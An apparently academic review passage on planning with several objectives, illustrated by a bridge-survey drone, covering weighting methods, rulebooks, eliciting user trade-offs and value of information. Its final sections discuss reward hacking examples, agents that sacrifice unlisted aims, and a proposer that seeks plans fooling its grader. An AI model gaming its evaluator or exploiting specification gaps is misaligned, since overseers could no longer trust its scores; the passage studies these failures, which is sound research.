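These limits are hard goals, like the 20% battery reserve, so the planner reports failure if no plan meets them all. In the mapping example, if quiet must be at least 0.4 and the planner maximises coverage, it chooses the partial survey, which it could not choose under any set of weights.

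The drawback of a hard minimum is that the planner ignores how far a plan falls above or below it. If the minimum for quiet is 0.4, the planner rejects a plan that scores 0.399, however good its coverage, and gives a plan that scores 0.95 no more credit for quiet than one that scores 0.4.

The best policy also depends on whether a limit applies to every flight or to the average. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* points out that acting at random may be the best way to meet a limit on an average, as when an animal forages, say, half the time to stay within its risk budget. If the county asks only that quiet be 0.4 on average, the best policy is to fly the full survey with probability 0.6 and otherwise stay at base. Average coverage is then 0.6, compared with 0.45 for the partial survey. This policy might suit a season of daily flights, but on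 any one day there is a 60% chance that the drone disturbs every nest.

### Non-linear utility

A weighted sum values each extra unit of a criterion the same. A non-linear utility drops that assumption. The planner maximises

u(f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))

for whatever function u fits the user's preferences. If the county cares most about avoiding a very bad score, u could be the smaller of coverage and quiet. The partial survey then gets 0.45 and the extremes get 0. (This particular u needs a tie-break, since it also gives 0.45 to a plan with coverage of 0.45 and quiet of 0.9.) Shaikh and Goodrich's interface has a similar effect. It picks the path whose rescaled scores are closest in proportion to the user's mix, so an equal mix would select the partial survey.

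When outcomes are uncertain, the user also has to say when u applies. Mertens and colleagues set out three possibilities, where G is the list of total scores from one run, rₜ the scores at step t, and E the average over chance:

- u(E[G]) applies the utility to long-run averages.
- E[u(G)] applies it to each complete run and then averages.
- E[Σ γᵗu(rₜ)] applies it at every step and adds up the results.

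With a weighted sum, all three lead to the same choice, but with the smaller-of-two utility they can lead to different ones. A coin toss between the full survey and staying at base has average scores of 0.5 and 0.5, so the first formula gives it 0.5 and ranks it above the partial survey. The second gives it 0, because one of the two scores is 0 in each outcome.

One problem can need more than one of these formulas. In an example from Mertens and colleagues, a company schedules three workers for jobs with toxic substances. A single large dose, a month's total and a long-run average each harm the workers differently. They argue that existing methods handle only one of these timescales at a time.

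Non-linear utilities are also harder to plan with because the value of the next picture can depend on what the drone has already collected. The planner therefore has to keep running totals as part of its state. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) give an approximation method with provable guarantees for the second formula, and report that it can do substantially better than the alternatives they tried. Similarly, when costs depend on the worst moment of a route, as in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), the planner has to store the worst moment so far.

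### Rulebooks and unranked rules

All these methods require the user to settle every trade-off. Engineers at the self-driving car company nuTonomy wanted to leave some open. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a specification made of rules and a partial order of priority, so some pairs of rules can be left unranked. Each rule assigns a trajectory a score for how badly it violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

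In their example, a car comes up behind an obstacle and has four options. It can stop (a), squeeze past within its lane (b), cross the lane boundary to leave more room (c), or do the same on a longer path (d). The top rule is to avoid getting stuck, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. Between them are two rules that are not ranked against each other, to stay in lane and to keep clear of obstacles. So b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d. But b and c are not comparable, because b breaks the clearance rule and c breaks the lane rule.

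Developers can then complete the order. If staying in lane ranks higher, b is best, and if clearance ranks higher, c is best. Censi and colleagues proved that adding a priority between two rules never reverses a preference that the rulebook already implied. Neither does adding a new rule below all the others, or merging two equally ranked rules into one score, such as a weighted sum. So one authority can set the safety rules for everyone and let the manufacturer specify the rest. In 2019 the company's code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

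Because rules have degrees of violation, the planner can always return a plan. If it can't avoid a collision, braking still reduces the violation of a rule that measures the energy of the impact. In one simulation, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car doing 9.5 metres a second, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse than others, it stayed in its lane.

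If every rule has its own rank, a rulebook is a strict priority order, and tiny differences on a high-ranked rule can again override large differences on lower ones. If some rules are unranked, the planner may be unable to compare two plans. Siler and Cox note in *Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences* that the user may then be indifferent, or may have a preference the planner doesn't know about. If the user is indifferent, the planner can take either plan. Otherwise it should show the user both, and the next section covers how to ask.

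### Is one number enough?

The choice of method depends partly on whether a single number can capture several aims, which is disputed. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising one reward signal is enough to account for all intelligent abilities. They wrote that such a signal "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treated methods with several objectives as special cases that a general solution would cover.

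Vamplew and colleagues disagree, because they think a list of rewards is more general than a single reward. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but a method for single rewards can't always handle lists. They cite the plans that no weights can select, and strict priorities, which a single number can't always represent.

The mapping drone's partial survey is weaker evidence here than it looks, because it only rules out weighted sums. The smaller of coverage and quiet is also a single number, and maximising it selects the partial survey. The best reply on Silver's side is that once a user has settled on a utility function, its output is one number. This reply is backed by a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If preferences over gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity (the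 first four conditions listed in the previous section), then maximising the expected value of one number represents those preferences exactly.

Work since 2025 examines what happens when those conditions fail. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider a case where continuity fails, as it did for the county's battery reserve, because any chance of one outcome, however small, is worse than any gamble that excludes it. Representing these preferences takes two numbers, one for safety and one for ordinary reward, with reward compared only when safety is equal. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas*, limits on averages break independence instead, because the best policy may have to be random, whereas a single reward always has a best policy that is not random.

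How much this matters depends on whether anyone has such preferences. Since every flight carries some risk, a county that put safety first in Shakerinava and colleagues' sense would never let the drone take off. For a fixed, finite set of plans, a large enough weight can also produce the same ranking as a strict priority. The planner will prefer the north route to the centre one only if coverage weighs more than 100 times as much as quiet. But a weight chosen for one set of routes may not work for others. If a revised plan offers 0.001 more coverage for the same loss of quiet, the weight would have to exceed 500 for the planner to prefer that plan.

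Another argument from Vamplew and colleagues is the most relevant to planners that revise their plans. An agent that keeps its criteria separate can prepare plans for several possible trade-offs and switch when the user's priorities change. If it has only seen the total, it has no separate scores to re-weight. Separate scores also help it recognise a trade-off that nobody has considered. In their example, a parrot is loose in an automated factory, and the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, it should ask someone or shut down safely.

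Silver and colleagues could answer that an agent with one reward might develop separate internal objectives, as animals evolved hunger and thirst. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory, but say it is more practical to design the objectives in. That seems right for a planner whose user can already name the criteria. The same concern also arises in systems that learn rewards from human feedback. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward from each stream of feedback, on the grounds that a single learned reward can conflate distinct criteria.

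A single number can represent most trade-offs that a user has settled, but it records them poorly. A planner that may have to revise its plan should store the separate scores and combine them only when choosing a plan.

### Which method to use

| Method | Suits | When an option disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Criteria that trade at a steady rate, such as fuel and time | The other plans keep their order, provided the units and ranges are fixed |
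| Strict priority | A first criterion on which plans often tie, such as whether a delivery arrives | The other plans keep their order, but a tiny difference may decide the next choice |
| Priority with slack | A main aim with some room for others | The cut-off moves, so even losing a plan the planner had rejected can change its choice |
| Limits | Things the user won't trade, such as a battery reserve | The planner takes the best plan within the limits, or reports failure if there is none |
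| Non-linear utility | Cases where balance matters, or where extra units are worth less and less | The other plans keep their order, but the planner needs its running totals |
| Rulebook | Many rules from different authorities, some of them unranked | Existing comparisons still hold, but several plans may be left with no winner |

Even when the order of the remaining plans is stable, the second-ranked plan can be very different from the first. With a weight of 0.52 on coverage, the mapping drone flies the full survey. If wind rules that out, the drone stays at base, because staying scores 0.48 and the partial survey scores 0.45, and the county gets no pictures. With a weight of 0.6, the drone would fly the partial survey instead.

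Limits can have the same effect. Requiring quiet of at least 0.4 and requiring coverage of at least 0.4 both lead to the partial survey at first. If the partial survey becomes impossible, the drone stays at base under the first limit and disturbs every nest under the second. Before take-off, the county should therefore remove the planner's first choice from its options, see what it picks instead, and change the trade-offs if the answer is unacceptable.

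For the bridge survey, a mixture of methods works best. The battery reserve and the return time stay as limits, while a weighted sum combines pictures and heron minutes. The weight on heron minutes is fixed in points per minute so that it stays the same when routes close.

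## Finding out which trade-offs the user would accept

Every method in the previous section needs someone to supply a weight, an order of priority or a limit. Users often can't do this well before they have seen some plans.

Suppose the county first asks for a flood survey plan that covers three standing bridges with no low flight over the heron colony. Of the four plans in the earlier table, only the plan B, D, E qualifies. But at the table's rate of two points for each minute of low flight, the county would prefer the plan A, B, D, which its request excludes by setting a separate cut-off for disturbance.

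People tend to state requirements as fixed limits but judge complete options differently, letting a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the first observation from Einhorn's 1970 work and the second from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. It also draws on consumer-choice research, which found that people often learn what they would accept only when they see actual options. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 may gladly eat at lower-rated ones for less than half the price, but can't say beforehand how much lower, because that depends on which restaurants there are.

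The acceptable plans are those the user would accept on seeing them, whether or not the specification admits them.

### Planning before the goals are settled

The Mars rover teams used their planning program, MAPGEN, only after the scientists had agreed on their goals. Smith wanted to bring the planner in much earlier. The planner would propose plans, the scientists would criticise them and add constraints, and it would plan again, until the scientists had worked out both a plan and what they wanted from it.

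He expected that questioning the scientists directly would annoy them and be very slow to produce an answer. The scientists seldom chose one whole plan over another. More often they stated conditions on parts of a plan, such as doing at most one of two activities unless energy remained after the primary goals. Few people would think of such a condition before seeing a plan that included both activities.

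The planner would have to obey such conditions, offer several substantially different plans, and explain why it left something out. Smith also noted that the scientists' preferences depended heavily on the rover's state and resources, and changed as they made discoveries. He argued from mission experience and ran no experiment.

### Scoring a revised request

Zhang and colleagues' ReSHAPE test measures how well an agent revises a request before planning starts. The agent receives the fixed part of a request (for a trip, the destination, dates and party size), the available options, and an initial specification. It consults the user and returns a revised specification. A separate planner, which has no contact with the user, then looks for a plan that satisfies the revised specification.

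The user is simulated. Its hidden profile determines whether it would accept any legal plan, meaning any complete plan that respects the fixed part of the request. The rules are:

- *Utility.* The profile holds six preferences of low, medium or high importance, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A plan gains when its options beat the user's expectation on one of these and loses when they fall short. The weighted result lies between −1 and 1, less a penalty for overspending, which is tiny at 10% over budget and 0.2 at 50% over.
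- *Acceptance threshold.* If p₀ is the best plan that the initial specification admits, the user accepts plan p only if U(p) ≥ U(p₀) − 0.05.
- *Deal-breaker.* The user rejects any plan that breaks one particular condition, whatever its utility. The agent doesn't know which condition this is.

A plain list of conditions can't describe the plans such a user accepts, so the specification language has a form for trade-offs:

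cᵢ ∨ (cᵢ⁻ ∧ cⱼ)

A plan must meet condition cᵢ, or meet a relaxed version cᵢ⁻ together with a compensating condition cⱼ on something else. For example, restaurants must have a rating of at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals average under $30.

A specification's recall is the share of acceptable plans that it admits, and its precision is the share of admitted plans that are acceptable. Both measures cover every legal plan and weight each one by the distance between its utility and the threshold, since a user hardly cares about borderline cases.

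The flood survey is small enough to work through using the net benefits from the earlier table. The best plan the county's request allows is B, D, E, with a net benefit of 75. If the county tolerates a loss of one point, the threshold is 74, and every plan except A, B, E is acceptable. Plans A, B, D (79) and A, B, E (69) then have a weight of 5 each; B, D, E has a weight of 1; and A, D, E (74) has a weight of 0.

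| Specification | Plans admitted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No low flight | B, D, E | 1/6 | 1 |
| No conditions | All four | 1 | 6/11 |
| No low flight, or up to eight minutes if the pictures are worth at least 90 points | All except A, B, E | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues converted existing planning benchmarks into 88 travel and 87 shopping instances. In each, they included one trade-off that the user would accept but the request rules out. A planner running on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash delivered an acceptable plan for 12% of the travel requests as written. Adding the one correct trade-off raised this to 55%. Discarding all the user's conditions instead lowered it to 8%, because the planner had far too many unacceptable plans to choose from. A second planner, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, went from 14% to 47% with the trade-off. In shopping, the trade-off raised the Gemini planner's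 rate from 26% to 38% and GPT-6 Luna's from 22% to 57%.

The researchers kept only instances in which the trade-off mattered, so the jump from 12% to 55% indicates how much a missing trade-off can worsen the results, not how often real requests have one missing.

### Asking questions and showing plans

Agents had ten units of feedback and used one for each answer to a question or user verdict on a plan. Fourteen agent systems tried the travel instances, and their specifications led to acceptable plans in 10% to 47% of cases. Most of the specifications had precision close to that of the correct trade-off, but none admitted more than 32% of the acceptable plans by weight, compared with 54% for the correct trade-off. Three quarters of the agents' actions were questions about preferences or their own checks of candidate plans, and only a tenth showed the user a plan.

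To find out whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash four sets of instructions, each allowing one kind of interaction:

- Ask about one attribute at a time.
- Revise the request without consulting the user.
- Show single plans that the current specification excludes.
- Show pairs of excluded plans, designed to test a suspected trade-off.

| Specification from | Precision | Recall | F₁ | Acceptable plan delivered |
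|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial request | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12% |
| Revising alone | 6.9 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Asking | 14.7 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 22% |
| Showing pairs | 14.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 26% |
| Showing single plans | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.0 | 35% |
| Correct trade-off | 26.5 | 53.8 | 21.5 | 55% |

F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. Scores range from 0 to 100. Each is an average over instances, so the F₁ column can't be calculated from the precision and recall columns. Showing single plans scored 9.7 F₁ points higher than asking, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 15. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of Gemini, the gap was 11.2 points.

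One instance shows how asking the user questions fails. Two people want three days in Savannah for $1,400. Their request says that restaurants should list at most two cuisines on average, which the user hardly cares about. It omits the price of meals, which the user cares about most. Only three of the 23 restaurants list so few cuisines, so the request allows just 20 of 7.4 million legal plans, although 51,915 are acceptable. The agent that asked questions used all ten, was told among other things that the user preferred fewer cuisines, and returned the request unchanged. The agent that showed the user one plan at a time found that the user would accept three cuisines and a slightly higher budget. Its final specification allowed 47,420 plans, of which 41% were acceptable.

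The comparison puts asking questions at a disadvantage, though. Agents could ask about only one attribute at a time, and only which direction the user preferred or how important the attribute was. They could not ask, "Would you accept more cuisines if the meals were cheaper?" An answer about one attribute also used as much of the budget as a verdict on a three-day itinerary, which takes a real person longer to give. The results are good evidence against questions about single attributes, but they don't show how well a direct question about a trade-off would work.

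Showing plans has not yet clearly improved the final outcome. Gemini 3.6 Flash delivered acceptable plans in 31% to 36% of cases when it could interact freely, about the same as the 35% when it showed single plans. The better way of showing plans also depends on the planner. GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 40% of cases with specifications from pairs of plans, compared with 34% with those from single plans. Pairs worked well when the agent guessed the right trade-off, but it ended with a meaningful trade-off in only 28 of 88 instances. In the Savannah instance, it guessed that the user would trade cuisines for better ratings, but the user would actually trade them for cheaper meals.

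An agent should first show the user plans that the initial request excluded, and later concentrate on ruling out plans the user would reject. A single verdict on an excluded plan was enough to double the acceptance rate of the initial request. After about four units of feedback, recall kept rising but acceptance did not, because a planner needs only one good plan and by then had plenty to find. Acceptance was instead limited by the number of bad plans.

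### How far to trust a simulated user

Zhang and colleagues checked their simulated user against 20 students. Each student read descriptions of six travellers and chose, on each traveller's behalf, between a plan that fitted the request and one that didn't. The plan outside the request offered the planted trade-off in half the cases. In the rest it was a decoy, which made the same sacrifice for something the traveller didn't value. For each traveller, six to eight out of ten students chose the outside plan when it offered the planted trade-off, and zero to five did when it was a decoy. The majority's choice matched the simulated user's in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and the students split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time, the highest score any fixed set of answers could get given how much the students disagreed.

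This supports the utility formula as a model of how people apply stated preferences. It is weaker evidence about travellers' own preferences, because the students were working from a written description of someone else's.

The most serious limit is that the simulated user's preferences never change. The case for showing plans began with the idea that people discover what they want by looking at options, but this user's utility is fixed before the conversation starts, and the plans only reveal it. A real person might raise their standards after seeing five good plans, or settle for the first tolerable one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up can't show which kind of interaction works best when preferences change.

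Each instance also contains only one trade-off. The scores cover only one set of options, which matters for a planner that will later revise its plan. In Savannah, the agent that showed single plans raised the limit on cuisines to four and the budget to $1,538, without connecting either to the price of meals. This worked well enough with the restaurants available. If the cheap ones closed, the looser limits would still allow expensive meals, even though this user cares a great deal about meal prices. The correct trade-off would exclude most of those meals.

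### Choosing which plans to show

A user can look at only a few plans, so the planner has to pick them well. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, cover two situations. In the first, the planner knows nothing about the user's preferences and tries to find plans that are far apart. If A and A′ are the sets of actions in two plans, the distance between the plans is

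δ = 1 − |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|

which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The planner can also compare the states that the plans pass through, or their causal links, which record the actions that supply conditions other actions need. It then looks for k plans that are all at least some distance d apart. In tests on delivery problems, finding them one at a time worked better than searching for all k together, although a poor early choice can leave no room for the rest.

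The distance between plans is a crude guide to what a user cares about. In the flood survey, any two of the four plans share two of the four pictures they include between them, so if only photographing actions count, every pair is 0.5 apart. But A, B, D and A, B, E both take the drone over the colony for eight minutes, while B, D, E avoids it. A county that saw only the first two would miss its main choice, which is whether to fly over the colony. Smith's test is better here. He wanted alternative plans to reflect different assumptions about what the goals are worth and what the actions use up.

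In the second situation, the planner knows which criteria matter but not their weights. Suppose the user wants to keep both time and cost low, with an unknown weight w on time and 1 − w on cost. Nguyen and colleagues score a set of plans P by the result the user can expect after picking the best plan in it:

ICP(P) = ∫ h(w) · min over p in P of [w · time(p) + (1 − w) · cost(p)] dw

Here w runs from 0 to 1, h(w) is how likely each weight is, and lower Integrated Convex Preference (ICP) scores are better. Their example has seven plans, three of which are best for some weight. These three have (time, cost) values of (4, 25), (7, 15) and (12, 5). If all weights are equally likely, showing only the cheapest plan scores 8.5. Adding the fastest lowers the score to 7.36, and adding the middle one as well lowers it only to 7.32, so the first two are nearly as useful as all three.

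Because the measure relies on weighted sums, it can miss plans that some users would want. A fourth plan, (10, 12), is undominated, but no weights favour it, so it is never included in the set. Someone who had to finish within ten units of time, as cheaply as possible, would choose that plan.

### Explaining which aims conflict

The planner can also tell the user which aims can't be achieved together, without using weights. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool that finds every minimal conflict, which is a set of aims that no plan can achieve together, though some plan can achieve the rest if the user gives up any one of them. In their example, two trucks with little fuel deliver packages around a town. If the user asks why the red truck takes a certain road, the answer is that otherwise packages 0 and 2 could not travel in the same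 truck.

For the flood survey, let N stand for no low flight, and let the other aims be pictures of A, B, D and E. The drone has range for three bridges and can't reach A without crossing the colony, so there are two minimal conflicts:

{A, N} and {A, B, D, E}

To resolve both conflicts, the county must give up at least one aim from each. It can give up A, which is in both, or it can give up N along with one of B, D and E. These four options lead to the same four plans as before, but the county can now see what it would give up under each plan without assigning points to anything. If the wind changes, the planner has to work out the conflicts again.

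Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested whether such explanations help. They recruited 100 people for each of three planning problems, assigned points to the aims, and paid a bonus for high totals. Half the participants could ask why a plan failed to meet an aim. In a problem about a family's afternoon, this group found better plans throughout the half-hour session. In a delivery problem, they were clearly ahead from the fifteenth minute. In a Mars rover problem, they led at first, but the other group caught up and the difference was not statistically significant. The rover problem had 102 minimal conflicts, compared with 25 in the family problem and 37 in the delivery problem. People who had used the tool before did better on the rover problem.

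These results probably make the explanations look slightly more useful than they are. Eifler and colleagues excluded participants who could ask questions but never did. This may have removed some of the least engaged people from that group, and the same filter could not be applied to the group that had no option to ask.

The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of aims. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the family problem with 19 aims, which had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal ways of resolving them. That is too many for a user to read through, so a language model interpreted users' questions and summarised the answers, while a conventional planner worked out the conflicts. Among 131 participants, those who used the language model rated the explanations as more helpful than did those who chose from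 fixed questions and got template answers. Their plans were hardly better, averaging 20.8 points out of 27 against 20.5, a difference well within chance.

In both studies, the participants knew how many points each aim was worth. The experiments therefore tested whether explanations help people find a good combination of aims, not whether they help people decide what the aims are worth. Conflicts also cover only listed aims, and the next section deals with unlisted ones.

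### When a question is worth the delay

Consulting the user takes time, and a drone in the air is using up its battery. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard rule from decision theory. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best plan given the planner's current beliefs b, and let bᵧ be its beliefs after it hears answer y. The value of a question is

Σ P(y) · V(bᵧ) − V(b)

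summed over the possible answers. The planner should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose the county has never said how much it minds disturbing the herons. From past surveys, the planner estimates a 60% chance that the right penalty is one point per minute of disturbance and a 40% chance that it is four. The planner is again choosing between A, B, D, which scores 95 points minus eight times the per-minute penalty, and B, D, E, which scores 75 regardless of the penalty.

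| | Charge of 1 (60%) | Charge of 4 (40%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 87 | 63 | 77.4 |
| B, D, E | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Better plan once the charge is known | 87 | 75 | 82.2 |

If the drone doesn't ask, it should fly A, B, D, which has an expected value of 77.4 points. With the answer, the expected value rises to 82.2, so the question is worth 4.8 points. If each minute of hovering loses the county one point, because the engineer has less time with the pictures, the question is worth asking as long as the answer comes within 4.8 minutes.

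The county doesn't have to name a charge. The planner can show it both plans and ask which it prefers, which settles the choice just as well. By contrast, there is no point in asking how much a picture of D is worth, because D is in both plans and the answer can't change which is better. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general rule that a question has no positive value as information if its answer changes neither the planner's beliefs, nor what it may do, nor the value of its actions. (Asking for permission to act is covered in a later section.)

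The value of asking a question depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If every figure in the table were ten times larger, the planner would be just as unsure about the charge, but the question would be worth 48 points. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts that uncertainty should matter most to rational agents when mistakes are serious. A planner that asks whenever its confidence drops below a fixed level ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared their rule with such thresholds on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their method uses a language model to estimate the probabilities, and it looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together.

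A fixed penalty per minute can badly understate how much is lost by waiting. If four minutes of hovering would use up the battery charge the drone needs for its third bridge, its best options after the wait are A and D, worth 62 or 38 points depending on the answer, or B and D, worth 55. Even knowing the answer, it can expect only 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 55 = 59.2 points, 18.2 fewer than if it had never asked. The planner has to compare the plans available now with those that will be left when the answer arrives.

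Sometimes it is better for the planner to start and let the user object than to ask first. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues found in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) that asking is not always efficient when the user can easily correct the agent after it acts. The user can easily correct the drone's route until the drone reaches the colony, but nobody can undo the disturbance it causes there.

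Since B and D are in both plans, the drone can send its question as it sets off and photograph those two first. Unless that order makes the route longer, waiting for the answer adds no flying time. If the drone leaves D without a reply from the county, it should go on to A, which has the higher expected value given the planner's information.

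## Allowing for aims that were left out

The drone could ask how much the herons mattered because the county had put them in the specification. If nobody had thought of the herons, the planner would have ranked the four plans by the value of their pictures alone, and A, B, D would have won with 95 points. The eight minutes over the colony would not have lowered its score. If flying low also saved battery in a headwind, the planner would have chosen to fly low more often, because it could use the saved battery to take another picture. A planner will therefore sacrifice an unlisted aim whenever doing so helps a listed one.

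*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls this a negative side effect and distinguishes it from reward hacking (also known as specification gaming), in which the planner exploits a loophole in a listed aim. Its examples of reward hacking are a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so it can collect more, and a racing boat in a video game that circles for points instead of winning the race. Similarly, if the drone's program counts any picture taken within 100 metres of a bridge as a photograph of the bridge, the drone could meet that aim with a picture of fog.

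### A model of omitted aims

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission does serious harm. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that the user cares about:

s = (s₁, …, s_L)

The user's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. So does a constraint function C(s), which represents shared resources and must stay at or below zero. Once the resources run out, improving one attribute means giving up some of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The user gives the agent an objective that covers only J of the L attributes, and the agent keeps increasing that objective for as long as the constraint allows.

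The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unlisted attribute ends up at its floor. The proof is that if an unlisted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could score higher by lowering it slightly and putting the freed resources into a listed attribute.

In a small example, the county has 12 hours of drone flying a day to divide among bridges, levees and farms. The value of each job is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour on a job is worth the most. The specification covers only bridges and levees. The planner starts with the allocation in the top row and works down.

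| Bridges | Levees | Farms | Score on the specification | Value to the county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The score rises with each row, but the value to the county peaks in the third row and ends below where it started. A county that checked the results early would have thought the specification was working well.

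The loss stops at 4.90 because farms can't get fewer than zero hours, which are worth zero. The second theorem covers losses that have no such limit. It has two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with U(s) ≥ u is compact.) Diminishing returns, as in the flying hours, are a typical reason for this.
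- At least one unlisted attribute has a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, no choice of listed attributes protects the user. For any level of utility, there is a floor low enough that the agent eventually drives utility to that level or below. For example, if the value of surveying farms were the logarithm of the hours spent, the county's loss would grow without limit as those hours were cut towards zero.

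The theorem describes an agent that optimises indefinitely, in a world where every attribute competes for the same resources. A planner choosing among four routes for one afternoon optimises far less, and pursuing the listed aims also advances some of the omitted ones. The result is more worrying for a planner that runs every day and keeps finding better ways to raise its score.

### Correcting the objective along the way

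Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two repairs. The first holds every unlisted attribute at its current level, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain for the user. In the county's case, farms would keep their ten hours. The other two hours are already evenly split, so the county would be no better or worse off.

With the second repair, the user checks the state at regular intervals and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the agent off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the agent might wreck an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The researchers therefore add the assumption that the agent wastes nothing, and takes from unlisted attributes only what it puts into listed ones. The user can then guarantee an improvement, at least for small changes, by listing the J attributes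 with the highest sensitivity:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This is roughly what the user would gain by putting the next unit of resources into attribute i. At the start, an extra hour of flying is worth 0.50 on bridges or levees and 0.16 on farms, so the original list is correct. At four hours each, an extra hour is worth 0.25 on all three, and the county should stop the planner. If the planner has already reached the fourth row when somebody checks, an extra hour is worth 0.35 on farms and 0.22 on the other jobs, so farms belong on the list. The guarantee holds only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often the user checks.

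Combining the two repairs works even better. The user lists only the most and least sensitive attributes, holds the rest constant, and repeats this as the sensitivities change. If the county starts with bridges and farms, the planner assigns 5.5 hours to each and leaves levees at one hour, for a value of 5.69. Pairing levees with bridges next raises the value to 5.95. Further rounds bring it as close to 6 as the county likes, and no round lowers it.

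All of this requires the user to see the whole state and know how much each attribute matters. It works for aims that are too numerous to list at once, but not for aims that nobody has noticed.

### Why revision adds exposure

People usually test a specification against a few situations when they write it. A county that expects the drone to photograph A, B and D may have checked that route on a map and found nothing to worry about except the herons. If the wind then closes the route, the drone may take a new one over a camp for evacuees, which the county never considered because the first route went nowhere near it. The specification doesn't mention the camp, so the planner has no reason to avoid it. The county checked only the first route on the map, so the revised plan relies on the written aims alone.

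Every search also gives the planner another chance to choose a plan because of a mistake in its score. The score of a plan is its true value plus some error. Even if the errors average zero, the plan with the highest score is likely to have a positive one. If all the plans are equally good and their errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the average overestimate for the winner is:

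| Plans compared | Overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the drone's scores have a typical error of five points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good plans looks 7.7 points better than it is, which is more than the four-point gap between A, B, D and B, D, E. If a planner searches ten times, finds ten new plans each time and keeps the highest-scoring plan overall, it has in effect picked the best of 100.

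Equally good plans are the extreme case. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the best of 100 plans scores about 3.5 above the average, and half of that lead is real. Searching widely is still worthwhile, but the planner should discount the top plan's score. An error that affects all plans equally does not change their ranking.

Omitted aims cause a more dangerous kind of error than random noise does. A plan may score well because it damages something missing from the list of aims, as when the drone saves battery by flying low over the colony. A wider search is more likely to find such plans, and averaging repeated scores won't remove the error.

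### Whether to aim at evaluations at all

Some researchers think it is a mistake to build agents that maximise a score. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, told the interview podcast AXRP (2021) that he didn't consider objective maximisation "a very good specification language" for agents. The fuller argument is about a design in which one part proposes plans, another grades them, and the proposer aims only to get high grades.

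Suppose the designer wants diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. The proposer looks for plans with high estimates, so a plan that causes the grader to overestimate is as good for its purposes as one that produces many diamonds. If the proposer searches all possible plans, it will find the ones that cause the largest overestimates, so the grader would have to estimate accurately even for those. Similarly, a child who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work can gain by misleading her, unlike a child who cares about working hard.

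This objection doesn't apply to every use of scores. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but their goal isn't a high evaluation. A grader that approves only a few fixed plans is also hard to fool, but the user has to know those plans already.

Critics reply that giving an agent the aim directly has the same weakness. A designer who tries to train an agent to want diamonds may accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds, and it will then pursue pictures. They also think the argument assumes a weak grader, and that a better one could examine the reasoning behind a plan, reject plans that search for the grader's errors, and favour plans similar to ones with known results.

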